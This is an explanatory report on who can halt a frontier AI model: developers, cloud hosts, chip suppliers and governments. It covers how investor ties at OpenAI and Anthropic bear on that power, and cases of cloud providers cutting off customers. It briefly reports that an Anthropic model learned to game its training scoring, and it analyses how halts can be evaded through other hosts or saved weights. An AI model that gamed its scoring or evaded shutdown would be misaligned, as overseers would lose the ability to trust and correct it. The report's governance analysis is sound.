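# How ties between cloud companies and AI developers affect who can halt a frontier model

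## What it means to halt a frontier model, and who can do it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, such as the newest of Anthropic's Claude models or of OpenAI's GPT series. Training one and running it for the public both take a very large number of specialised chips, and Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of the chips they use. In this report, a developer's host is any company whose data centres train or run its model. The best-known are the hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale: Amazon (whose cloud business is AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google.

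Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among Anthropic's backers, along with the chipmaker Nvidia. The three cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models to their own customers and develop competing models. So when somebody wants a frontier model stopped, the company that controls the machines may also own part of the developer and earn money from every use of the model.

Lawmakers have begun to ask for AI "kill switches", but *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) points out that it remains unclear who would pull the switch and what it would shut off. This is partly because "halting a model" can mean several different acts, and the person who can perform one often cannot perform another.

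### From chips to customers

A developer trains a model by running a program on a large cluster of chips. The program adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Further training, called post-training, turns the model into a usable assistant. The finished weights are stored in very large computer files that can be copied like any others, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

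Running a model to produce answers is called inference. To serve many customers at once, the developer loads copies of the weights onto groups of chips in several data centres and spreads the requests among them. The host starts, stops and configures those machines through its control plane, which is separate from the machines doing customers' work. The host can therefore stop the machines without understanding the model running on them.

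Customers can use the developer's own service or buy the model from a cloud company, through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. The second route is model resale, and resale arrangements differ in a way that matters a good deal for a halt. When AWS (2026) announced Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, it offered the model on its cloud both through Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates.

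On Bedrock, AWS is the operator. It keeps a separate deployment account for each model provider, and the providers cannot access those accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS has also restricted itself to some degree. The Bedrock machines that handle weights have no remote-login tools and accept only signed software, according to an AWS text in HKU SPACE's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. AWS also holds evidence of misuse, since it stores all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks under the terms in its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Google's arrangement looks similar, at least from a customer's post on a Microsoft forum. In *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*, Sondre (2026) described Claude on both Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI as running on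 the cloud provider's own infrastructure.

In Microsoft Foundry, by contrast, Claude runs on chips in Azure but Anthropic operates the inference. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states this, and Microsoft confirms it. Tech Wire Asia (2026) describes a second Foundry option, in which Anthropic's own infrastructure handles the prompts, possibly outside Azure. Microsoft itself operates OpenAI's models on Azure, as InfoQ (2026) reported. Either Microsoft or the developer may therefore operate a model "on Azure".

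### Four kinds of halt

An invented example can distinguish the parties' roles. A developer called Tarn trained a model called Petrel on Cloud A, using chips that Cloud A designed. Tarn serves its own customers from machines it rents on Cloud A and Cloud B. Cloud A also resells Petrel from machines that Cloud A operates, as Amazon does with Claude on Bedrock. Cloud B resells Petrel the way Microsoft resells Claude in Foundry, with Tarn as the operator. Tarn's engineers use Petrel to write code, and Tarn is using Cloud A to train a successor, starting from Petrel's weights.

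The mildest halt, a serving halt, ends customer access but leaves the weights and other work in place. Tarn can do most of it alone, since it knows its customers' accounts and controls the software that answers them. It can switch Petrel off in its own service and in Cloud B's resale within minutes, but it has to ask Cloud A to withdraw the model from A's resale. Cloud A, acting against Tarn's wishes, could drop Petrel from its catalogue and suspend Tarn's account, but customers on Cloud B would still have the model, and Tarn could shift traffic there if B had chips to spare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the same weakness in a host's power to halt a model, since customers can migrate to providers in less regulated countries and the host can't reach chips on a company's own premises. A government acts by sending an order to a company that controls the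 machines, as the US government did to Anthropic in June 2026.

Even a complete serving halt may not stop everything an agent does. An agent is a program that uses the model to act through other software on a user's behalf. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, identifies at least six places where someone could halt such a system: the model, its interfaces to tools and services, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different firms usually control them. If Tarn stops Petrel from answering, a customer's agent may still be running elsewhere and carry out instructions it has already received from Petrel. A halt at any of these places also can't recall a payment or an email that the agent has already sent.

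Ending internal use is a separate step, and it is hard for outsiders to take. Only Tarn knows which of its staff and automated jobs call Petrel. Cloud A can see that Tarn's machines are busy, but ordinarily can't see which model is on them. Its only sure method is to shut down everything Tarn rents from it, which would still leave the copies on Cloud B. A government would need Tarn's logs or an inspector inside the company. Developers sometimes restrict internal use on their own, though in the one recent example the restriction was partial and development continued. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Perez recounts that OpenAI paused the internal activities that did not meet its strengthened security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments.

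A host seems best able to halt a model during training, because a large run uses many chips in known buildings. Cloud A could end Tarn's run through its control plane. But developers save the weights at intervals during training, so Tarn would lose only the work since the last save and could resume wherever it found suitable chips. Tarn could also stop the run itself, perhaps without anyone noticing. Anthropic rolled back training of its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after finding that the model had learned to game its scoring, and in April it froze some of its training environments. According to Perez, it disclosed neither until August. If outsiders could not see those pauses, they would probably have found it just as hard to detect a run that continued after an order to stop.

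For a government, the difficulty is mostly getting the necessary information. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training, post-training and inference as three separate capacities, all of which require knowing where the chips are and which data centres to watch. Post-training is especially hard to detect because it can need far fewer chips than the original training run, and much of it consists of having the model produce answers and scoring them, which from outside looks like ordinary use of the model.

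A full halt stops all use of the model, including the developer's own, and any further training of it. If Tarn is willing to halt Petrel, it needs only Cloud A's help with the resale copy. If Tarn refuses, Cloud A and Cloud B have to act together, and each might be unaware that the other has been asked.

The final kind of halt is to secure or delete every copy of the weights, without which the other three cannot last. Petrel's weights are in Tarn's training storage on Cloud A, in saved versions from earlier in training, in backups, on the serving machines of both clouds, and in the resale account that Tarn cannot enter. Engineers may have made further copies for experiments. Only Tarn could draw up anything like a full list, and even Tarn could not prove it complete. Deleting the weights also destroys evidence and rules out a restart. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN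 INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Perez notes that the bill would also require these developers to preserve, rather than delete, the weights and operating records when an official orders a stop. Congress had not passed it by late November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended.

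A stolen copy would escape all of this, but it would still need chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that running a frontier model at scale still takes specialised hardware, which is usually in centralised clusters and costs more than most people could pay. Hosts therefore keep some leverage even over leaked weights, though decentralised networks could weaken it. The evidence for such networks is modest so far. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (individual weights) over ordinary internet connections between continents, which is far below frontier scale.

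The table sets the practical levers against the people who hold them. It leaves aside whether each has a legal right to pull them.

| Halt | Developer | Host | Chip supplier | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End customer access | Switches off its own service; asks the host to withdraw any resale copy the host operates | Withdraws the model from resale; suspends the developer's account | None over chips already in place | Orders the developer or host to act |
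| End internal use | Revokes access for staff and automated jobs | Cuts off everything the developer rents | None over chips already in place | Orders the developer to act; needs logs or inspectors to check |
| Stop training | Ends the run and keeps the saved weights | Stops the machines | Withholds chips for later runs | Orders a stop; restricts chip sales |
| Secure or delete the weights | Locks or deletes the copies it can reach | Locks or deletes copies in its own accounts and storage | None | Orders or seizes; must first find every copy |

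A chip supplier such as Nvidia can do little to halt a model because it has no general switch for hardware it has sold. Researchers have proposed chips that need a periodic licence signal to keep working, and Ansari describes withholding the signal from chips diverted to a forbidden country. Barnett and colleagues rate the technological readiness of using hardware features to restrict what chips do as low, the grade they give to methods that lack even working prototypes. Amazon and Google are partial exceptions because they design AI chips and also own the buildings where those chips run, so they can stop the chips in their role as hosts.

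A government depends almost entirely on others to halt a model. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none in force that covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. A government can still use another law to order a company to act, but it then relies on that company to know where the model is running and to report truthfully that the model has stopped.

### Five ties between host and developer

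Most of these levers belong to the developer or the host, and the two are usually connected. The five common ties are shares, minimum commitments, hosting, resale and custom chips. The question in each case is whether a given tie adds someone who can stop the model or someone with a reason to keep it running.

A cloud company that owns shares in a developer has a financial reason to care about a long halt, which would lower the value of its stake. Whether the shares also give it a say in the decision depends on their terms. According to Anthropic's *FORM S-1 REGISTRATION STATEMENT* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of stock that carries no votes except where the law requires them. A cloud company with only that stock can lose money in a halt without having a vote on it.

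A minimum commitment is a sum a developer owes a host over a contract's life, whether or not it uses the capacity. If Tarn halts Petrel, its income drops but its bill to Cloud A does not, so the pressure falls first on Tarn. Cloud A is safe only as long as Tarn can pay, though it might rent the idle machines to somebody else if the contract allows it. Tarn's ability to pay matters because the sums are large. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

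Hosting is the tie that gives a cloud company control over the machines a model runs on, and the company earns income for every hour they run. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that cloud firms gain whichever AI product succeeds, because each chatbot answer incurs a computing cost that customers pay back to the cloud company. By that argument, a host has the best means of stopping a model but also a standing financial reason not to. That reason is weaker if other customers are waiting for the same chips.

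Resale can add a second operator. Cloud A can withdraw its copy of Petrel on its own, but Tarn needs Cloud A's cooperation to withdraw that copy. Cloud B gains much less control through resale, because Tarn runs the machines there. A reseller also gains its own customers, who will complain if the model disappears. Microsoft's position with OpenAI goes further than ordinary resale. BCLP's *WHERE DEPENDENCE SITS* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two best-known partnerships, reports that Microsoft has access to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, may build OpenAI's models into its own products, and shares in revenue. Amazon has no comparable rights over Claude. Halting OpenAI's models would therefore affect products Microsoft sells under its own name, and OpenAI would need Microsoft's cooperation to halt them on machines Microsoft operates.

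Custom chips affect how much leverage a cloud host gains by threatening to evict a developer. Developers tune their training software to particular hardware, and BCLP judges that moving a model family to another chip design takes significant engineering effort, though somewhat less for inference than for training. Anthropic spreads the risk by using Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Tarn relies on Cloud A's chips for training. If Cloud A evicted it, Petrel could keep answering customers from Cloud B, but training of its successor would be delayed until Tarn's engineers rewrote the training software. Eviction would also hurt Cloud A, which would have to find another customer for chips that most other companies' software isn't written to use.

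## Investor rights at OpenAI and Anthropic

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, but OpenAI and Anthropic both designed their governance to prevent cloud companies from gaining a say over a halt by owning shares. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic stock with almost no votes, and Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when the board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023. The board still reversed the dismissal within five days, partly because Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff jobs.

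### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2023 it had a for-profit subsidiary that trained and sold the models, but the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors could buy stakes in the subsidiary without getting a vote on that board. Microsoft, the largest investor, owned 49% of the subsidiary, according to *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* (Meyer, 2023).

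At about noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, the board told Sam Altman, the chief executive, that it was dismissing him. It said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with it, and it named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning, according to testimony reported in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. To reassure customers, Microsoft said that day that its contract gave it "full access to everything we need" for its product plans.

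On Saturday, the press reported that Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital were seeking Altman's return. The board agreed in principle to resign and take Altman back, but let the deadline for doing so pass. Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Nadella mediating, but the board instead hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. Late that night, Microsoft announced that Altman, Brockman and some colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team, and reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*).

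By Monday 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down. Fortune (2023) reported that they were ready to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter and apologised.

The board reversed its decision on Tuesday night, and Altman returned as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on an interim board with Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an internal investigation.

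### What Microsoft had in place of a vote

Microsoft's job offer had the most visible effect. Researchers who walk out of a frontier developer normally lose their pay, their computers and the models they were working on, and Microsoft offered to replace much of that. In court in May 2026, Nadella acknowledged offering to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). The maximum was about a third of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation in an employee share sale it had been preparing.

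Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology made the offer more credible. If OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft would still have the models and could keep building on them. Nadella told the court that "it all just doesn't disappear" and that Microsoft had "agency", Courthouse News reported. When a lawyer asked about his earlier podcast remark that Microsoft was below, above and around OpenAI, Nadella said he had been talking about the technology.

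Microsoft also owned the machines OpenAI relied on. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had therefore diverted scarce machines from its own AI teams, GeekWire reported. Microsoft did not publicly threaten to cut OpenAI off, and its statements all promised to continue the partnership. But if OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, it could plausibly have used them, its licence and its machines to carry on OpenAI's work in-house, while the board kept legal control of a company with few employees.

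Microsoft's influence on the reversal is hard to measure. The employees had their own reasons to want Altman back, including the share sale, which his dismissal had put at risk, and the board had explained itself poorly. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and told the court that the aim was to help the board keep its staff, because a mass departure would have hurt both companies. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, testified that Microsoft was a critical if indirect player, according to California Insider. These accounts are compatible, because whatever Nadella intended, the offer gave the employees somewhere to go and made their threat believable. The trial did not settle the matter, because the jury found that Elon Musk had brought the case too late.

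Microsoft's alternative, hiring nearly everyone at OpenAI, carried a regulatory risk because it would have looked much like an acquisition. Competition regulators had little to object to while Microsoft held only a minority stake, but Fortune suggested that this might have changed if the board had not given in.

OpenAI's models kept running throughout that week, and nobody was trying to halt one. The episode is still relevant because a board that ordered a halt would need employees to carry it out. If most of them disagreed and a host offered them jobs, machines and a licence, the order might not last. But employees who thought a model was dangerous might support a halt, and a board that published its evidence would be in a stronger position than OpenAI's board was in 2023.

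Microsoft also had some influence over who joined the new board. Nadella disapproved of two possible directors, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene and the investor Bing Gordon, because of their ties to competitors. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave Greene a "strong, strong no" in a text thread that included Altman, according to trial exhibits reported by GeekWire. One person Nadella had suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board in March 2024. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked what he thought and that the board could have ignored his views.

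Meyer reported that Microsoft had wanted a seat on OpenAI's board but did not get one. It accepted a non-voting observer position, which let its representative attend meetings and see confidential information, according to TechCentral's *Microsoft to take non-voting position on OpenAI board* (2023). Microsoft gave up the position in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

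### Microsoft's terms with OpenAI since then

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints those directors. Microsoft and OpenAI signed new terms at the same time and loosened them again in 2026.

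| Term | November 2023 | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | Reported 49% of the profit-making arm | About 27% | About 23% |
| Microsoft's returns | Capped | Cap on investment returns removed | Payments from OpenAI's revenue reportedly capped at $38 billion |
| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive | Extended to 2032 | Still runs to 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can buy computing | Azure | Any provider | Any provider |
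| Where OpenAI can sell | Azure | Some products on any cloud; developer access to models mainly through Azure | All products on any cloud |

The new terms make a long halt more expensive for Microsoft. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reported from the trial. The restructuring removed the limits on that return. When the two companies announced it, they valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

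Changes to Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI have made it harder for Microsoft to halt OpenAI's models on its own. In 2023 OpenAI ran on Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft could have taken down OpenAI's public services by itself. In 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, and since the 2026 amendment OpenAI has been free to sell all its products through other clouds.

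Amazon is one of the new hosts. Data Center Frontier's *OpenAI and the Rise of the Multi-Cloud AI Factory* (March 2026) cited reports that OpenAI planned to use up to two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. OpenAI's contract with AWS could grow by as much as $100 billion, and Amazon might invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon was already a host and investor for Anthropic, so the deal would make it a host and investor for two competing developers.

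Microsoft's licence is the contract term that could most complicate a halt ordered by OpenAI. In 2023 it allowed Nadella to promise customers continuity while OpenAI was in disarray. If OpenAI's board wanted to withdraw a model, Microsoft would still hold the technology and operate copies on Azure. Whether Microsoft could lawfully keep serving them would depend on how the contract treats a suspension for safety reasons.

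OpenAI's formal internal power to halt a model rests with its safety and security committee. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose the company's 2025 restructuring on terms that let the committee stop a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, although the two boards otherwise have the same members, according to Courthouse News. Having a chair outside the company's board makes the committee somewhat better placed to accept the consequences of a halt, but it would still have to rely on the company's staff, as the 2023 board did.

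### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic separates voting power from financial ownership more thoroughly than OpenAI does. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
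| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choosing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company set up by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | None |

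The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, whose job is to keep the company focused on its public purpose. Because the trust chooses most of the directors, it can indirectly decide who runs the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the interests of people a model could harm against shareholders' returns. That should make an expensive halt easier for them to defend.

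The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz, who expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take control after that. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a sound governance body but doubts that it is a safety body. According to contracts filed with the prospectus and described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also votes some shares owned by charities through two irrevocable proxies. In practice, a decision to halt Claude would therefore fall to Amodei, the other founders, and the directors, most of them chosen by the trust.

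Amazon and Google have no formal say in whether Anthropic halts a model. After the public offering, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in nonvoting Class N shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). These shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Amazon could therefore sell its shares to a buyer who could vote, but the founders would still hold 50.1% of the votes.

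Amazon's financial interest is larger than its percentage suggests because it also holds convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the notes had a face value of $6.2 billion and convert into about 1.84 billion Class N shares, at roughly $3.37 each. Only about 293 million of those shares were issued at the offering, because an ownership cap limits how much Amazon can convert at once. If Amazon converted all the notes, it would own 23.6% of the company but still have no ordinary votes. Google's contract caps its ownership at 14.99%.

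A partner without votes can still have leverage, as Anthropic acknowledges. It told prospective shareholders that its cloud partners' overlapping roles create conflicts of interest that are difficult to anticipate or mitigate. It warned that the partners may favour their own computing needs over Anthropic's and may learn things about its business that help their competing models.

Cloud companies' marketplaces accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's sales between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The marketplaces bill customers, collect the money and pass it on to Anthropic after taking a fee. If Amazon objected to a halt, or wanted one that Anthropic opposed, its control of those customer accounts would probably give it more influence than its shares.

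Some of the partners' investment has conditions too. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, which are redacted in the published contract, and that Amazon's money depends on milestones for computing capacity. A long halt would reduce revenue and might cause Anthropic to miss a target and lose funding. Anthropic could perhaps bear that loss, since Mowshowitz estimates that it had about $131 billion on hand before the offering, which was to raise another $81 billion.

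### What the competition inquiries found

Competition authorities have also asked whether these investments give the cloud companies control over the developers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), opened an inquiry in January 2024. A year later, the agency's staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

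The FTC staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity, certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity, and, in some cases, a share of the developers' revenue. The deals required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, and gave the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff were concerned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to switch hosts and for other companies to obtain chips and skilled people. The staff's report was a market study and did not require the companies to change anything.

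The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at the same three partnerships under merger law. It can review a deal only if one company has gained at least "material influence" over another, meaning it can materially affect the other's policy. The two higher levels are de facto control, where a company effectively decides the other's policy without a majority of the votes, and outright control.

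In September 2024 the CMA dropped its Amazon–Anthropic case because Anthropic's UK business was too small to meet the legal thresholds, so it did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence. Two months later it concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained de facto control. It took into account that OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft for computing.

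The OpenAI decision fits the events of November 2023 fairly well. Microsoft did not know the dismissal was coming and could not prevent it, but it could affect what happened next. The two Anthropic decisions are weaker evidence about the present, because Amazon and Google have since invested far more. Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026 alone, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Lichtenberg reported that Khan told Axios in the week of the public offering that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

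Material influence under merger law is also different from the power to halt a model. A host could lack material influence over a developer's policy and still be able to shut down the machines the developer uses. The FTC staff's findings on switching costs are more useful here because they concern how badly a developer would suffer if its host acted against it.

### Whether a stake makes a host resist a halt

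Apart from voting rights, the stakes are large enough that they could affect how a host behaves when asked to help stop a model. Nolan found that Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. Over the first nine months of the year, its gains on private investments, mostly Anthropic, came to $62.9 billion. At the offering price of $83 a share, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion, according to Lichtenberg. The two companies had invested roughly $51 billion in total.

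Suppose a halt of Claude lasted several months and Anthropic's share price fell by a fifth. Amazon's shares in Anthropic would lose about $32 billion in value, and the notes it has yet to convert, worth about $128 billion at the offering price, would lose roughly another $26 billion. Amazon (2026) reported company-wide operating income of $28.1 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so the paper loss would equal about two quarters of operating income.

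Not all of that loss would appear in Amazon's profits. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that Amazon records changes in the notes' value outside reported profit. The paper reports that the notes made up $146.2 billion of the $238.7 billion at which Amazon valued its whole Anthropic position in September 2026. But investors can now follow the losses daily because Anthropic's shares trade on a public exchange.

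One reason to think Amazon could afford a halt is its other income. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reported that AWS earned $17.8 billion in operating income in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year before. Amazon's net income that quarter also provides limited evidence. It fell by only 2.4%, even though the year-earlier profit had included a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on Anthropic that did not recur on that scale. Growth in Amazon's ordinary business made up most of the difference.

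Anthropic is also not a large customer by Amazon's standards. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that its minimum commitment is about 1.5% of Amazon's annual revenue. Amazon might also find other users for the idle chips. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that customers were "gobbling" up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Trainium chips are harder to rent out again than Nvidia's, but OpenAI's plan to use them would give Amazon a second very large customer whose software runs on them.

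Amazon is weaker on cash, having spent $42.4 billion more than it took in over the year to September 2026, largely because it was building data centres. A fall in Anthropic's share price costs Amazon no cash unless it sells. But if Amazon wanted to sell some of its shares to pay for construction, a halt would reduce the cash it could raise.

The size of a host's stake does not reliably predict how it will behave. Microsoft worked hard to protect its investment in November 2023, when OpenAI seemed about to fall apart. Amazon holds a large stake in Anthropic, but it gave a warning about Fable 5 in the events around the US government's June 2026 order. A host also has to consider its reputation and its other customers, and a serious accident with a model it runs could harm it more than a fall in the value of one investment.

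The type of halt probably matters more than the size of the stake. If only Claude stopped, some customers would move to Google's Gemini, Amazon's own Nova models or OpenAI's models on AWS, and the hosts would recover part of what they lost. A halt of all frontier models would remove those alternatives, reduce the value of Amazon's stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and leave chips idle across its data centres, with few other customers able to take them. Amazon would therefore lose much less if one developer stopped than if all of them did, and its investment in OpenAI widens the difference.

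## Three customers cut off by their cloud provider

Cloud companies can cut off customers without a court's permission, and they sometimes do. Amazon cut off the social network Parler in January 2021. In 2025, Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy and part of the Israeli army's intelligence agency, Unit 8200. None of the three built frontier models or had received billions in investment from its host, so Amazon and Microsoft had much less to lose than Amazon would if it cut off Anthropic. The cases are still the best evidence of how fast a host can act on its own authority and how much of their work customers can save.

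### Amazon and Parler

Parler began in 2018 as a conservative alternative to Twitter, with very light moderation, and ran on AWS from that June. By January 2021 it claimed 15 million accounts. AWS said it had complained to Parler for weeks about posts that encouraged violence, but Parler said AWS had seemed eager to expand the contract.

On 6 January, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Twitter and Facebook banned Trump two days later, and new users rushed to Parler, which fell behind on moderation and later acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. On Saturday 9 January, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 the following night. Parler went offline overnight on Sunday, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021).

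Parler sued on Monday morning and asked the court to make AWS restore the service while the case proceeded. It argued that its contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. The contract contained such a clause, but the next clause let AWS terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it had the right to suspend, and AWS could suspend any customer in breach. Parler did not deny that some of the posts broke AWS's rules. On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the request, finding that Parler was unlikely to win on the contract and that the public interest did not favour making AWS host violent content.

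The decision covered only the temporary order, so Parler could still pursue damages. But the temporary order often matters most for an online service, because users leave long before a trial. Parler said the suspension threatened it with "extinction", but it also conceded that money could compensate for much of the harm, which weakened its request. A frontier developer could have the same difficulty, since much of its harm would be lost sales, which money can also compensate.

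On the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones site on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle*). It returned in mid-February, about five weeks after the cutoff, on SkySilk, a much smaller American host.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025, the EU imposed sanctions that covered Nayara, an Indian refiner 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. By 28 July, Microsoft had stopped serving Nayara, though the company's use of Microsoft's services was not the problem. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global.

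Nayara received no warning, and its internal workflows and communications collapsed at once, Outlook Business reported. The company also complained that it could not access its own data, though it had paid for its licences in full, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

Nayara took Microsoft to the Delhi High Court, arguing that the company had acted on its own reading of EU sanctions and that neither Indian nor US law supported the suspension. The court issued notice of the petition on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services before the hearing, ThePrint reported. The cutoff had lasted days. Nayara thanked the court for intervening promptly and said the judges had disposed of the case in its favour, according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). Because Microsoft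 had already restored the services, the court probably never had to decide whether EU sanctions justified a suspension in India.

The damage seems to have been limited. Nayara cut back refining that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. When the services came back, Nayara said its data was intact.

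The case suggests that a host unsure whether a sanction covers a customer may cut the customer off before settling the legal question. A frontier developer with customers and hosts in many countries could be cut off in the same way. It could also recover quickly, as Nayara did, if a court in another country took up its complaint.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft took much longer to act against Unit 8200 because it first had to find out what the unit was doing. In May 2025, after employees and members of the public raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm's inquiry had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry ran on other companies' clouds.

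On 6 August, The Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance. Sources said the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes of data in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

Microsoft's privacy commitments to customers prevented the investigators from opening the unit's files, so they worked from the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that these records contained evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He acknowledged that the newspaper had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company could not obtain.

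On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled specific storage and AI services, citing its terms of service, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It had told Israeli officials of the violation late the previous week, and Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the ministry had a chance to show that its use complied. Microsoft acted without a court order and kept selling the ministry other software and cloud services.

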